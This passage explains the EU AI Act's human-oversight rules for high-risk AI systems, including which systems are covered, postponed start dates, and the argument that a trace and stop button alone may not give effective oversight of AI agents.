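For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in certain police, border and asylum uses. A separate article requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

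The Act treats two main groups of systems as high-risk. The first covers systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, with some exceptions for minor tasks. The second covers AI in products that already need outside safety checks under EU law, such as many medical devices. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally fall under Article 14, but one that fixes code or plans a trip usually would not.

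The rules were due to start on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. The rules now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

A long trace and a stop button may not meet the Act's requirement for effective oversight, even if they appear to cover much of the list. The Magentic-UI participants had a complete trace and still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers. A provider would have a stronger case if it planted known errors in realistic work and measured how many its users caught.
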